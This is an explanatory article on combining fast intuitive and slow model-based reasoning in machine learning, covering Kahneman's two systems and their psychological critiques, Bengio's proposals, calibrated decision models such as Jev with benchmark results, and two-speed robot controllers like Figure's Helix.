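# Designing machine learning systems that combine fast intuition (System 1) with slow model-based reasoning (System 2)

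## Kahneman's two systems and the machine learning ideas matched to them

Some machine learning systems combine a fast part with a slow part. The fast part answers in a single pass from what it has learned, while the slow part spends extra computation on a case, in several steps, before it answers. Researchers often call these parts System 1 and System 2, labels that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous for fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking in humans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is a well-known example. Its neural networks suggest promising moves and score positions, and a search procedure plays out possible continuations before the program commits to a move.

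Designers hope that the combination will use little computation on routine cases and handle new cases more carefully than a habit can. The second hope is the contested one, and it depends on whether a machine with both parts performs better than a single trained network in settings unlike its training data.

### Two kinds of thinking

In *Of 2 Minds*, the reprinted first chapter of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman explains the distinction partly through arithmetic. Anyone who can add gets the answer to 2 + 2 automatically and cannot stop it from coming to mind. Most people see at once that 17 × 24 is a multiplication and that 12,609 and 123 are implausible answers, but they cannot rule out 568 without some work. They can find the answer by multiplying 17 × 20 to get 340, holding that in memory, multiplying 17 × 4 to get 68, and adding the two to get 408. During this work,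 the heart speeds up and the pupils widen. The pupils shrink again when the person finds the answer or gives up.

In Kahneman's definition, System 1 operates quickly and automatically, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control. System 2 directs attention to the mental activities that demand it. Attention is limited, so effortful tasks interfere with each other, and Kahneman advises against working out 17 × 24 while turning left into dense traffic. He counts driving on an empty road as a System 1 activity, along with finding a strong chess move if you are a chess master. People learn both skills, and long practice makes them automatic.

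Kahneman describes the two systems as running side by side. System 1 keeps producing impressions and impulses, and System 2 usually accepts them with little change. System 2 does more when System 1 has no answer, when something surprising happens, or when the person is about to make a mistake. Kahneman also warns that the systems are "useful fictions", a shorthand for describing mental activities, and says that his colleagues frown on talk of little agents inside the head. He gave a similar caution in Fridman's podcast interview, *Daniel Kahneman*, saying that the word "system" is a bit misleading and that it is easier to think of System 1 as a family of activities. Some psychologists object to dividing the mind into two systems at all.

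The two-system idea is much older than Kahneman's 2011 book. William James, who died in 1910, distinguished associative thought, which only reproduces past experience, from true reasoning, which could help a person deal with unprecedented situations, much as a map helps a traveller get around an obstacle. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed a dual-process account of reasoning in 1974. In Evans's later version, heuristic processes select the information that seems relevant and analytic processes then make a judgement from it, so information dropped at the first stage never reaches the second. In 1996, Steven Sloman contrasted an associative system, which works by similarity and past co-occurrence, with a rule-based system that can suppress the associative answer but cannot get rid of it. Kahneman illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with fins at their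 ends still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the neutral names System 1 and System 2. Kahneman still used "intuition" and "reasoning" in 2003 but adopted their terms in the 2011 book, where most AI researchers met the idea.

### A commuter and a closed road

One driving example illustrates most of the machine learning terms matched to the two systems. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) describes someone who is driving home from the office and chatting with a passenger when a road block appears, and who then has to ask for quiet in order to think. Suppose this driver has crossed the same bridge every evening for five years, and roadworks closed it this afternoon. Out of habit, the driver would go all the way to the barrier, because every turn before it looks the same as usual.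 By thinking about the closure and using a map, the driver could compare the remaining roads and choose another.

The habit corresponds to a *policy*, a learned mapping directly from situations to actions, which here maps being at the petrol station to turning left. Researchers write it as *a* = π(*s*), where *s* is the state, or situation, and *a* is the action. Using a policy is quick because it takes one evaluation of π. But π does not record why turning left was a good idea. If nothing in *s* reflects the closure, π(*s*) is still "left".

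The map corresponds to a *world model*, a component that predicts what will follow from a given state and action. For example, it predicts that if you turn right at the petrol station, you will be on Mill Lane in two minutes. In symbols, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the current state, *a* is the action and *s*′ is the next state. To choose an action with this model, a machine also needs *search*, which means generating candidate actions or answers, evaluating them and improving on them step by step. In the driving example, search means adding up the minutes for the Mill Lane route and the ring road, keeping the faster one and looking for a shortcut in it. Applying *f* repeatedly predicts the result of a whole route before anyone drives it.

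Search can involve a very large number of plans. With three possible turns at each of ten junctions, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes to check. Bengio (2021), in *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, a lecture at the University of California, San Diego, says an agent should also keep a policy because it does not have time to run every possible plan through its world model when it has to act quickly.

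Machines can also learn to act in two ways. In *model-free learning*, a machine adjusts its policy by trial and reward and never learns to predict what happens next. The commuter does this by trying different routes on different evenings and repeating whichever was quickest. In *model-based learning*, a machine learns a world model from experience and uses it to choose actions, as when the commuter notes which street leads where and works out a route from the notes.

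Bengio, LeCun and Hinton argue in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021) that model-free learning needs far too many trials because a reward carries only a few bits of information. The model-free commuter, for example, learns only one number from an evening's drive, the minutes it took. The networks that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota, which learned without a world model, went through 45,000 years' worth of play before they could beat the world champions, according to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019). When the bridge closes, the model-free commuter has to try roads again, while the model-based commuter can cross the bridge off the map and plan a new route.

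A distribution here is the range of situations that could occur, together with how likely each one is. *In-distribution* cases come from the same distribution as the training data, such as another ordinary Tuesday on the bridge. *Out-of-distribution* cases come from a different one, such as the first evening of the roadworks or the first week in another city. Both terms are relative to the training data, so for a commuter who has met the same barrier a dozen times, the closure is in-distribution and the detour is already part of the habit.

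The distinction matters because the standard theory of machine learning assumes that training and test cases come from one distribution, *P*. Under that assumption, good results on enough training cases are evidence of good results on test cases. If the test cases come from another distribution, *Q*, this no longer follows from the theory, and Goyal and Bengio stress that a further assumption is needed about how *P* and *Q* are related. The commuter, for example, assumes without noticing that roadworks on a bridge leave the other streets where they were. Goyal and Bengio count out-of-distribution performance both on the first attempt and after a handful of examples from the new distribution, so finding a good detour on the third evening still counts as some success.

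A *causal model* is a world model that represents which variables affect which, so it can predict the effects of interventions. Suppose that on most evenings when the commuter gets home late, the car radio has announced heavy traffic. A model that records only correlations can predict a late arrival from the announcement. A causal model can also predict that switching the radio off will not get anybody home sooner.

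### How Bengio matched the two vocabularies

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep neural networks, matched Kahneman's two systems to machine learning in a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on 11 December 2019. One slide in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019) pairs System 1 (intuitive, fast, unconscious, habitual) with "Current DL", where DL is deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. It pairs System 2 (slow, logical, sequential, conscious, with planning and reasoning) with "Future DL". According to the transcript in Coconote's *Exploration of System 2 Recognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Bengio told the audience that he got the two concepts from Kahneman's book, and his main example was again a drive, first home along a known route and then through a strange city where the driver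 must read every sign.

Bengio wanted neural networks to do the planning and reasoning themselves, with trained System 1 abilities narrowing the search. Some researchers thought that larger networks, more data and faster computers would be enough. Bengio thought that current networks lacked something that size would not supply, because they needed too much data for each new task and still made stupid mistakes when conditions changed. Others wanted to go back to symbolic AI, in which people write down explicit rules and a program reasons with them. Bengio opposed even adding a rule-based reasoner to a network, because hand-written rules do not scale and cope badly with uncertainty, and classical search has to explore a huge number of combinations.

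In the abstract for the lecture, Bengio lists reasoning, planning, capturing causality and systematic generalisation (the ability to make sense of new combinations of familiar concepts) as System 2 tasks. An agent seldom stays within one distribution for long, because it moves about, other agents act, and its goals and sensors change. The assumption that training and test cases are alike therefore has to be replaced with another. Bengio proposed that a change in distribution usually comes from an intervention on only a few causes, which connects causality to handling new situations.

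His example was a pair of sunglasses. Putting them on changes nearly everything that reaches the retina, yet one variable, glasses on or off, accounts for all of the change. A learner whose model contains that variable has only one value to revise and should need very few new observations to revise it. Similarly, closing the bridge changes one link in the road network, and the predictions about every other street still hold.

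Kahneman told Fridman that deep learning was more like System 1 than System 2, because it matched patterns and anticipated what came next but could not reason or grasp causality. In the same conversation, Fridman said that LeCun expected this kind of pattern matching to start looking like System 2 without major changes to the networks.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), Booch, Fabiano and colleagues at IBM and several universities matched System 1 to machine learning and System 2 to the older AI techniques of logic, search and planning. They favoured building hybrids of the two, which Bengio had rejected. They called their match "a very loose parallel", partly because human System 1 has a basic grasp of cause and effect that they did not find in machine learning.

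The labels have shifted since Bengio's 2019 slide. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, classifies large language models as System 2 because they generate text one piece at a time and can write out intermediate reasoning. Roitman's System 1 models are small networks that turn an input into a decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one pass or a few. They can take 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes half a second to five seconds. Under the scheme on Bengio's slide, both kinds of network would have been System 1.

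The proposal has changed less than its labels. Its proponents say a machine should handle familiar cases with fast, specialised networks, such as one that tracks a car's position in its lane and another that adjusts the steering. When a case is new, a slower process should combine the relevant knowledge and search a causal model for a course of action, simulating actions that would be dangerous or expensive to try for real. The fast networks suggest candidates during the search so that the slow process need not examine every possibility, and with practice the solutions it finds become fast skills. A causal model divides knowledge into separate mechanisms, most of which still hold after any one change, and it can predict the effects of actions that nobody has taken before. Proponents therefore expect such a machine to handle new situations better than a network that has only learned the patterns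 in its training data. Goyal and Bengio add that how to combine these ingredients efficiently in one system is largely an open question.

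## Which features of the two systems a design should copy

Descriptions of System 1 and System 2 usually list opposite properties. System 1 is fast, effortless, unconscious and automatic, handles many things in parallel, works by association and is prone to error. System 2 is slow, effortful, conscious and controlled, takes one step at a time, follows rules and reaches correct answers. To an engineer, these are separate specifications. Speed is a limit on response time, and seriality is a constraint on the order of operations. A designer cannot simply build in accuracy, because only a test can establish it. A designer who wants to copy the list therefore needs to know whether its properties occur together, because if they do, building one might produce the others.

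### Properties that come apart

Several psychologists doubt that the features attributed to each system occur together. Keren and Schul, in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Melnikoff and Bargh, in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), focused on whether a process is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient (requiring little attention). They argued that nobody had shown these four properties to be correlated and that psychologists should drop the division into two types.

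The Cambridge blog post *Two Systems? and Summer Shut-Down* quotes their analogy with cars. A car may be a convertible or a hard-top, manual or automatic, petrol or electric. These divisions are real, but they don't sort cars into just two kinds, with every convertible running on petrol and every hard-top on a battery. Six such divisions give 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations, and a strict two-system theory allows only two.

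The best-known example of a System 1 mistake fits neither of those two. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Meyer and Frederick ran 59 studies of this problem with more than 73,000 participants. According to Nick Byrd's summary, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, they found that people often know how they arrived at 10 cents, apparently by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. The answer comes easily and is wrong, which matches the list, but it is also conscious and follows a rule of arithmetic.

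Rule use is a poor test for telling System 1 from System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, point out that any automatic process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense. Every neural network runs as a program, so the contrast between rules and association does little to distinguish the two systems in machines.

### Fast answers that are right

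Most designers hope that adding a slow part will make a system more accurate. On the standard account, System 1 first produces a tempting answer and System 2 sometimes corrects it, so a person who ends up right on a tricky problem should usually have started out wrong. Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this prediction in *Fast logic?* by asking people to answer each problem twice, first immediately and then with unlimited time.

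In some of Bago and De Neys's problems, a stereotype conflicted with the numbers. For example, a study includes 5 clowns and 995 accountants, and one participant, Person L, is funny. Is Person L more likely to be a clown or an accountant? The numbers favour the accountant, which they scored as correct. In other problems, belief conflicted with logic, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. There were also control problems, such as one with 995 clowns and 5 accountants, in which the tempting answer was correct.

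They ran four online experiments with 419 people, and in three of them they tried to make deliberation impossible during the first answer. One group had three seconds to answer, about as long as other people had needed just to read a problem and click. Another group had to remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid while answering. A third group had both the deadline and the dots, and the fourth was only told to give the first answer that came to mind. The average results across the four experiments for the problems with a conflict were as follows.

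| First answer, then final answer | Stereotype against numbers | Belief against logic |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

On the stereotype problems, 40.1% of final answers were right, and in three quarters of those cases (30.0 out of 40.1) the first answer was right too. On the logic problems, 88% of the correct final answers followed a correct first answer. The control problems suggest that people were not just guessing between the two options. Guessers would have done no better on the control problems, but there 91% of the stereotype answers and 73% of the logic answers were right both times. The time limit and the dots did not make correct first answers rarer. On the logic problems, answers that were right both times rose from 35% with instructions alone to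 50% with both burdens.

The standard account still fits part of the table. The largest group of answers was wrong both times, and on the rare occasions when people changed their minds, they took longer over the final answer. It is less clear how people reach correct first answers. Meyer and Frederick do not accept that most correct answers come from intuition, and in Byrd's own think-aloud studies, the share of correct answers given without reflection ranged from about 20% to 80%. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* suggests that many people who appear to use the numbers properly may be reacting to something irrelevant that happens to favor the same answer, such as how lopsided the numbers look. Similarly, a neural network can get the right answer from a cue that merely accompanies it in the training data, then fail in an unfamiliar setting where the cue is missing.

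De Neys later argued in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* that many of the field's difficulties come from "exclusivity", the assumption that some answers can come only from deliberation. A designer can easily build the same assumption into a machine by reserving a whole class of problems, such as logic or planning, for the slow part. Bago and De Neys's figures are a reason to first measure how well the fast part does on those problems.

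### Slow answers that are wrong

More thinking does not reliably repair a bad answer either. *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)* (Beucler and De Neys, 2026), a review of recent work, reports that telling people to stop and think improves their answers only slightly. Paying them for correct answers, even very large amounts, does not help much and sometimes makes their answers worse.

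*Thinking in Vain*, a preprint on stereotype problems like the one about the clowns, offers an explanation. In its model, a person gathers evidence until one answer has enough support. If that evidence leans towards the stereotype, waiting longer mostly adds more evidence for the stereotype. The model predicts that extra caution brings sharply diminishing gains. In data from 2,428 people, thinking longer did little to correct the errors of the most biased people.

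A slow part can fail in the same way, because search is limited by how accurately it evaluates the candidates. A commuter whose map still shows the closed bridge as open can plan for an hour and will keep choosing the bridge, since every comparison between routes uses the same mistaken entry.

### What Evans and Stanovich keep

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich accept much of this criticism. They had already replaced the names System 1 and System 2 with Type 1 and Type 2 processes, because the old names wrongly suggest that exactly two brain systems carry out these processes. They think most of the features usually listed for each type are correlates that appear only under some conditions, and they define the types by very few features. Intuitive processes are autonomous, which means that they run whenever their trigger appears and need hardly any working memory, the small store that holds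 what a person is currently thinking about. Deliberate processes need working memory and let people simulate situations that are not real.

Evans and Stanovich's evidence that the two systems differ in kind comes from experiments, brain imaging and differences between individuals. In one set of experiments, people judging whether conclusions followed from premises accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Under time pressure or a memory load, people relied more on belief and less on logic. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these burdens had only made the task harder, the errors would have been random instead of shifting toward belief. Bago and De Neys's results count against this argument, because people in their memory-load experiments did at least as well as those without a load.

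Critics have also attacked the reduced theory. In a 2018 exchange, Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson argued that a dual-process theory needs only one defining difference. Melnikoff and Bargh replied in *The Insidious Number Two* that a defining difference cannot yield predictions if it correlates with nothing else. They also quoted passages in which several of the same psychologists still described intuition as fast and undemanding.

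Evans and Stanovich predict that deliberate thinking will correlate with correct answers when people are motivated and the task is hard to solve from past experience. They expect the correlation to weaken when a familiar cue suggests the correct answer. As support, they cite the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Only about 10% of people get the abstract version right, and success on it correlates with higher cognitive ability. With certain realistic contents, that correlation largely disappears.

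Evans and Stanovich describe the same idea as a difference between environments. In a *benign* environment, the cues a person has practised on still point to good answers, and nobody is arranging those cues for their own advantage. In a *hostile* one, the practised cues are missing or somebody exploits them, as supermarkets do when they lay out their shelves. The closed bridge makes the commuter's environment hostile, because the petrol station still prompts a left turn. Their account gives a designer reason to expect the slow part to be worth using mainly in unfamiliar settings, but the evidence for it comes from people solving puzzles.

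### Kahneman on the machine learning reading

In a January 2020 conversation with Fridman, Kahneman placed deep learning on the side of System 1 and said that it lacked causality. But he also described the human System 1 as skilled and said that it "has a model of the world". On that description, System 1 already contains a world model, which many AI proposals assign to the slow part.

In December 2020, Kahneman spoke for about three minutes at *AI Debate 2*, an online event that MONTREAL.AI organised with the psychologist Gary Marcus. The event's page lists his remark under the title "System 1 is not non-symbolic", which counts against the popular view that neural networks correspond to System 1 and symbolic programs to System 2. Booch and colleagues had proposed a loose version of that view earlier in the year. Another speaker, the computer scientist Luis Lamb, described combining machine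 learning with logical reasoning as "in line with systems 1 and 2 of Kahneman". According to a blogger's account, flyingpenguin's *Kahneman Himself Clarifies Thinking Systems 1 and 2*, Kahneman instead said that System 1 is what happens to you, automatically and in parallel, while System 2 is something you do, one step after another.

In his 2011 book, Kahneman also assigns causal judgement to System 1. He describes experiments by the psychologist Albert Michotte in which one drawn square moves until it touches another, which then moves off. Viewers see the first square push the second, although they know these are only drawings. Kahneman lists among System 1's characteristics that it "infers and invents causes and intentions", and he says people are quick to find causes even where statistics would explain a pattern better. A designer who assigns causal judgement to the slow part alone, on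 the grounds that people work that way, is therefore misreading the book.

According to Kahneman, when someone sees one square push another, System 1 automatically judges that the first caused the second to move. Working out what would have happened if the first square had stopped short means considering an event that did not take place, which Evans and Stanovich's definition reserves for deliberate thought. Whether a machine's model of causes supports both kinds of judgement depends on how the model was built, not on how fast it runs.

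### The choices that remain

A designer who does not treat the features of each system as a bundle still has to choose how much computation to use on an answer, whether to include an explicit world model, whether to use one network or several, and whether to give every case the same effort. None of these choices determines the others.

| Design | Computation per answer | Explicit world model | Networks | Effort |
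|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Little | No | One | Fixed |
| Lane-tracking and steering networks in a car | Little | No | Several | Fixed |
| Reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps | Much | No | One | Varies with the case |
| Go program that plays out a set number of continuations for every move | Much | Yes, the rules of Go | One or more | Fixed |

*Computation per answer* is mostly a matter of money and time. Roitman estimates that a language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as a small specialised model. Extra computation can go into longer reasoning, more candidates or a larger network, and the psychology gives no reason to expect these to be equally useful.

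A *world model* is explicit if another component can give it a state and an action and get back a prediction. The commuter's map is explicit. A network trained only to choose turns may have learned a lot about the streets, but other components can't query it for the travel time along Mill Lane. A machine can also have a world model and use it sparingly, for instance by looking ahead only as far as the next junction.

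Psychology gives some support for building several fast networks, since Evans and Stanovich count face recognition, emotional reactions and thoroughly practised skills among the many different processes once lumped together as System 1. It also gives some support for separating the fast part from the slow part. Evans and Stanovich hold that two distinct types of process imply distinct cognitive and neurological systems, and they cite imaging studies in which different brain areas were active when people answered from logic and when they answered from belief. But a machine need not be laid out like a brain, and a reasoning model does its long reasoning with a single network.

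*Variable effort* requires an arbiter, the rule or component that decides whether the slow part runs. Stanovich distinguishes the ability to run a simulation from the disposition to start one. In one study that he and Evans cite, people of higher ability were better at keeping their beliefs from biasing their reasoning only when they were instructed to reason logically. Similarly, a machine with a good slow part can do badly because its arbiter seldom runs it, so a designer should test the slow part and the arbiter separately.

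### What simulating a hypothetical takes

Evans and Stanovich treat simulation as the only feature that is both defining and useful for new cases. Its main requirement is what Stanovich calls *cognitive decoupling*, which means keeping the representation of an imagined situation separate from that of the real one. Evans and Stanovich wrote about people, but the requirement applies fairly directly to software.

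Suppose the commuter is at the petrol station and considers turning right. The machine needs a record of the actual state, *s*, and a separate copy that it can alter. It applies the world model to the copy to get *s*′ = *f*(*s*, right), then applies the model to *s*′ to simulate the next turn, while *s* still records the car's position at the petrol station. If the machine overwrote *s*, it would start steering as though it were already on Mill Lane.

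The model must also give sensible predictions for actions that the machine does not normally take. A commuter who has turned left every evening for five years may have no data on right turns. To predict what would happen after a right turn, the commuter needs knowledge that carries over from other streets, which is one reason to build causal models.

The machine then needs memory for unfinished work. To compare two routes, it has to store the travel time so far on one while it works through the other, and remember which first turn each total belongs to. Human working memory is small, which is one reason people can compare only a few plans in their heads. A computer can store far more, so a designer does not need to copy that limit.

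Finally, the machine has to label its conclusions as predictions. "Mill Lane would take fourteen minutes" describes a drive that has not happened, so the machine should not store it with its records of real drives. The label matters most if the machine goes on learning from its own records. If its world model wrongly predicts that the ring road is clear, the road will be clear in every drive it imagines there, and without labels the machine will count each of those drives as fresh evidence that the road is clear.

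## Building the fast part from specialised models

The fast part answers routine cases in a single pass, attaches a confidence to each answer that the rest of the system can use, and proposes options to the slow part, which can only compare the options it is given. A policy that gives a probability to every action does all three. Suppose that at the petrol station the commuter's policy gives 0.90 to turning left, 0.07 to driving straight on and 0.03 to turning right. The most likely action is the answer, 0.90 is the confidence, and the ranked list is a set of proposals. Keeping only the two most likely actions at each of ten junctions cuts the number of possible routes from 3¹⁰ (59,049) to 2¹⁰ (1,024).

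The confidence is most useful if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be right. The arbiter can then weigh that figure against how much harm a mistake would do. The Brier score is a common measure of such probabilities. For a yes/no question it is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of yes and *y* is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. If the true probability of yes is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. Roitman gives the example of an email with a 70% chance of being spam. Stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while 0.9 and 0.5 both give 0.25. Training a model to lower this score therefore pushes its probabilities towards the true frequencies.

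### Modules that compete for the input

Bengio proposed that a change in the world usually alters only a few causes. If so, a network built from separate modules should have to relearn only a few modules after a change. *Recurrent independent mechanisms*, which Goyal, Bengio and others introduced in 2019, follow this idea. An ordinary recurrent network keeps a memory, or state, and updates all of it at every time step. Recurrent independent mechanisms instead use a set of recurrent modules with sparse connections, each active only when it is relevant (Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues, *System 0/1/2/3*, 2025).

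A driving network might have four modules that have learned to handle the lane, the traffic lights, the route and the car radio. Module *k* has its own state *h*ₖ and its own parameters. One time step runs as follows.

1. Each module computes a *query* from its state, a list of numbers that describes what it is looking for. Each part of the input, such as a patch of the camera image, supplies a *key* that describes what it contains.
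2. The network multiplies queries and keys together to get a match score for every pair. The lights module might match a red patch strongly, and the radio module might match nothing.
3. The modules compete, and a fixed number of them, say the best-matching two out of four, become active.
4. Each active module reads the parts of the input that it matched and updates its state with its own parameters. The other two keep their states unchanged.
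5. The active modules read a little from the states of the others, so that the lane module can learn that the lights module has seen red.

Competition is meant to make the modules specialise, so that if a city changes how its traffic lights look, the network can adjust only one module.

Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie tested whether specialisation really follows in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022). They generated artificial data from known rules, so they knew which rule lay behind each example and could check whether each module had taken charge of one. They compared four designs:

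- a monolithic network with no modules;
- a modular network that learned for itself which module to use;
- a modular network that made this choice only from the information that identifies the rule;
- a modular network in which the experimenters assigned every rule to its own module.

They trained each design on five numbers of rules, from 2 to 32, at five network sizes and in two training settings.

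The ordinary modular network generally beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly, and its modules specialised poorly. The network with assigned modules did much better, especially when there were many rules. Giving the network the location of the rule also helped, but its modules still did not specialise fully. A likely reason is that a module with a small early lead wins most of the competitions, gets most of the training and so keeps its lead.

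The case for modules is therefore strongest when the designer knows how the task divides, as with lane tracking and steering, and can train each part separately. A designer who leaves the division to training should log which modules are active on which inputs. If one module handles nearly every input, or several are always active together, the network is not modular in practice. This study used artificial data, and the rules behind real tasks are seldom known in advance.

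### Decision models

TypeSafe AI released Jev on 14 September 2026 and described it as the first "System One model". *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by the company's founder (Almeida, 2026), gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of 4.2 cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with no charge for output. Other companies and research groups released models with the same interface within weeks. Willison prefers the name "decision models" (*Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, 2026), which avoids confusion with Kahneman's System 1.

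A request to a decision model contains a *state* (a text or a record) and one or more questions about it. A question can ask the model to pick one of up to 255 options, to place the state on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels, or to judge a statement true or false. The model returns a probability for every possible answer and writes no text. Almeida says Jev therefore cannot hallucinate. Jev cannot return anything outside the possible answers, but it can still give a high probability to a wrong one.

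TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, but the open models show how an answer can come out of one pass. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes two methods. One gives an ordinary language model a prompt with labelled options and reads off the probability of each label as the next token. The other adds a small answering layer to the network. Kev, an open family with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, uses the second method, and *SecJev* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. The input is the state, the question and the options, with a marker after each option and a decision marker at the very end. A single pass produces a long list of numbers at every marker. Learned projections shorten each list to 256 numbers, giving **q** for the decision marker and **k**ᵢ for option *i*. The score of option *i* is

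*z*ᵢ = (**q** · **k**ᵢ) / √256

and its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all the options. Three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The options are part of the input, so the same network can choose between billing and shipping in one request and between two chess moves in the next.

*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 92,125 questions and 138 interactive environments. The table shows some of the results. Accuracy and Brier score measure judgements about a given input, such as whether a message is phishing. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The last column is the share of interactive tasks, such as shopping on a website, that each model completed.

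| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Brier score | Time per request | Interactive tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-2.0-Vega | 27 billion | 73.0% | 0.343 | 228 ms | 26.5% |
| Jev | unpublished | 72.6% | 0.349 | 321 ms | 17.4% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 9 billion | 70.9% | 0.369 | 304 ms | 12.4% |
| Decision-2.0-Kai | 0.6 billion | 50.3% | 0.537 | 72 ms | 2.2% |
| Laya | 0.4 billion | 44.5% | 0.660 | 136 ms | 1.3% |
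| Gemma-4-31B, a language model read in one pass | 31 billion | 73.9% | 0.474 | 60 ms | 32.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna, a fast language model that writes its answer | unpublished | 71.2% | 0.461 | 1,276 ms | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, a reasoning model | unpublished | 81.1% | 0.232 | 2,293 ms | not tested |

The times are only roughly comparable, because those for Jev, Microsoft-Decision-1, GPT-6 Luna and Claude include a trip over the internet.

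Gemma, an ordinary language model with no special training for decisions, was slightly more accurate than any of the decision models when Chen and colleagues read its answer from a single pass. Its confidence was not usable, however, because it gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of the questions but was right about 74% of the time. Such a model also leaves the slow part very little to search, since on those questions the alternatives share at most a thousandth of the probability.

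Chen and colleagues also compared five decision models with the language models they were built from. Brier scores improved in four of the five pairs and accuracy on single judgements improved in three, but accuracy on individual steps of agents' tasks fell in all five. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which extends the benchmark to images, video and audio, likewise concludes that training for decisions mainly improves the probabilities. On video, decision models had better Brier scores than their parent models in 10 of 12 pairs, while accuracy rose in some pairs and fell in others.

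Decision models do worst on questions that need several steps of reasoning, or facts that neither the state nor the model's training supplies. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested did worst on forecasting, which included predicting which of three energy commodities would rise most in price over the next 90 days. The best decision model got 48.3% of the forecasting questions right, against 61.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev classified the sentiment of film reviews with 96.5% accuracy but solved only 35.0% of short mystery stories. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García, 2026) found it about as accurate as a leading language model on research abstracts but much less accurate on complex diagnostic cases. Jev also trails general models at locating objects in images, with 73.9% correct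 against 87.3% for the best of them in *OmniDecisionBench* (2026). Quality also varies widely between products. On JudgeBench, which asks for the better of two answers, the 14 decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) scored between 66.6% and 84.6%.

If the question never changes, a designer may not need a decision model. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on up to about 6,000 examples per question, and it answered every test question correctly, including those Jev got wrong. The training and test examples came from the same templates, though, so the result is in-distribution. The classifier also learned a fixed rule and would need retraining whenever the rule changed, whereas a decision model reads the rule in the request.

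Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, propose an intermediate approach for Brazilian legal offices, which have to send each court letter to the right unit. Their model has about 313 million parameters and reads a description of each unit, so an office can reorganise without retraining it. It works down the organisation chart one choice at a time and can stop at any level by choosing "none of these". Mistakes compound across levels, so a model that is right 95% of the time at each of four levels reaches the correct unit only 81% of the time.

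### Fast controllers in robots

A robot needs a fast part because the world keeps moving while it computes. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 32 metres in the 2.3 seconds Claude Opus 5.5 took per request, and about 4.5 metres in the 0.32 seconds Jev took. Chen and colleagues included this delay in their driving, drone and video-game tests. While a model computed its answer, the simulation kept running for as long as that model usually takes, repeating the model's previous action, so slower models acted on older information.

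Many robot designers respond by running two networks at different speeds. The robotics company Figure announced one such system, Helix, in February 2025. Its "System 2" is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text. It runs 7 to 9 times a second, each time condensing the camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the drawer" into a single list of numbers. Its "System 1" is an 80-million-parameter network that runs 200 times a second. It combines the latest list with fresh camera images and joint positions and outputs movements for the arms, hands, head and torso. Each list from the large network guides between 22 and 29 consecutive movements.

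By the time the small network uses a list, the scene has changed a little. Figure trained the two networks together and gave the large one slightly older images than the small one, matching the delay on the real robot, so that the small network learned to work from outdated guidance.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, has a similar layout. The whole system has 2.2 billion parameters, including 1.34 billion in the vision-language model. That model runs 10 times a second, and a second network produces movements at 120 per second. In January 2026, Figure's Helix 02 added a third network underneath the other two, which runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact. Figure calls it System 0. Taniguchi and colleagues had already used that name in 2025 for the physics of the body itself, as in walking machines that can descend a slope without any computation.

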